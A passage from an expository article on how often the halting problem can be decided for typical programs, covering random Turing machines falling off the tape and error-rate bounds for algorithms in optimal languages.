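If a program's instructions are chosen at random, the machine is equally likely to move left or right each time it enters a new state, so the head follows a random walk. Half of all programs crash on the first step. A random walk eventually reaches any given point with probability 1, and this one falls off the left end of the tape within 10,000 steps about 99 percent of the time. A program with 100 billion states is very unlikely to repeat one in so few steps.

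The procedure therefore succeeds because almost all programs crash before doing anything interesting. If the tape is endless in both directions, programs cannot fall off the edge, and the argument fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov could then decide halting only for a smaller share of programs, including the roughly 13.5 percent that never halt because they contain no instruction to do so. They admit that it is unsatisfactory for the result to depend on such a detail. They add that if we counted every text with a syntax error as a program, almost all programs in an ordinary programming language would be trivial too.

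*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) avoids this by considering only optimal languages, which do not waste programs in this way. A language is optimal if its shortest program for any string is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest in any other language. In such a language, the share of programs of a given length that halt stays away from 0 and 1 as the length grows, and does not converge.

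For an optimal language, every algorithm for the halting problem fails on a share of programs that does not shrink to zero as programs get longer, giving either a wrong answer or none. Let H be the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Anyone who knows n and H can run all these programs until H of them have halted, then find a string that none of them printed. That string has a complexity greater than n, so describing H must take almost n bits.

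Suppose an algorithm fails on only one program in a billion. Counting the programs it classifies as halting gives H to within about a billionth of the total number of programs. Correcting this estimate takes about 30 fewer bits than describing H from scratch, and stating the error rate uses only a few of the bits saved. A lower error rate saves more bits, but no description of H can save more than a fixed number. So the error rate can't keep falling towards zero as the programs get longer.

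An algorithm that tosses coins has the same problem. We can add up the probabilities of its positive answers instead of counting the answers, and a deterministic program can estimate these probabilities by simulating the tosses. There is also a single positive error rate that every algorithm, with or without coins, reaches or exceeds at infinitely many lengths.

Coins do help with one weaker task. For any deterministic algorithm, the error rate eventually stays above some positive level, but some randomized algorithm has a positive chance of giving answers whose error rate comes arbitrarily close to zero at ever greater lengths. It uses its coins to choose how long to run the programs in each range of lengths, and these choices have to work infinitely often, but not every time. Different runs succeed at different lengths, so their average error rate at any given length need not be small.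 The runs also produce different answers, so the 1956 theorem does not apply. This advantage disappears as well if the algorithm may leave questions open but may never give a wrong answer.
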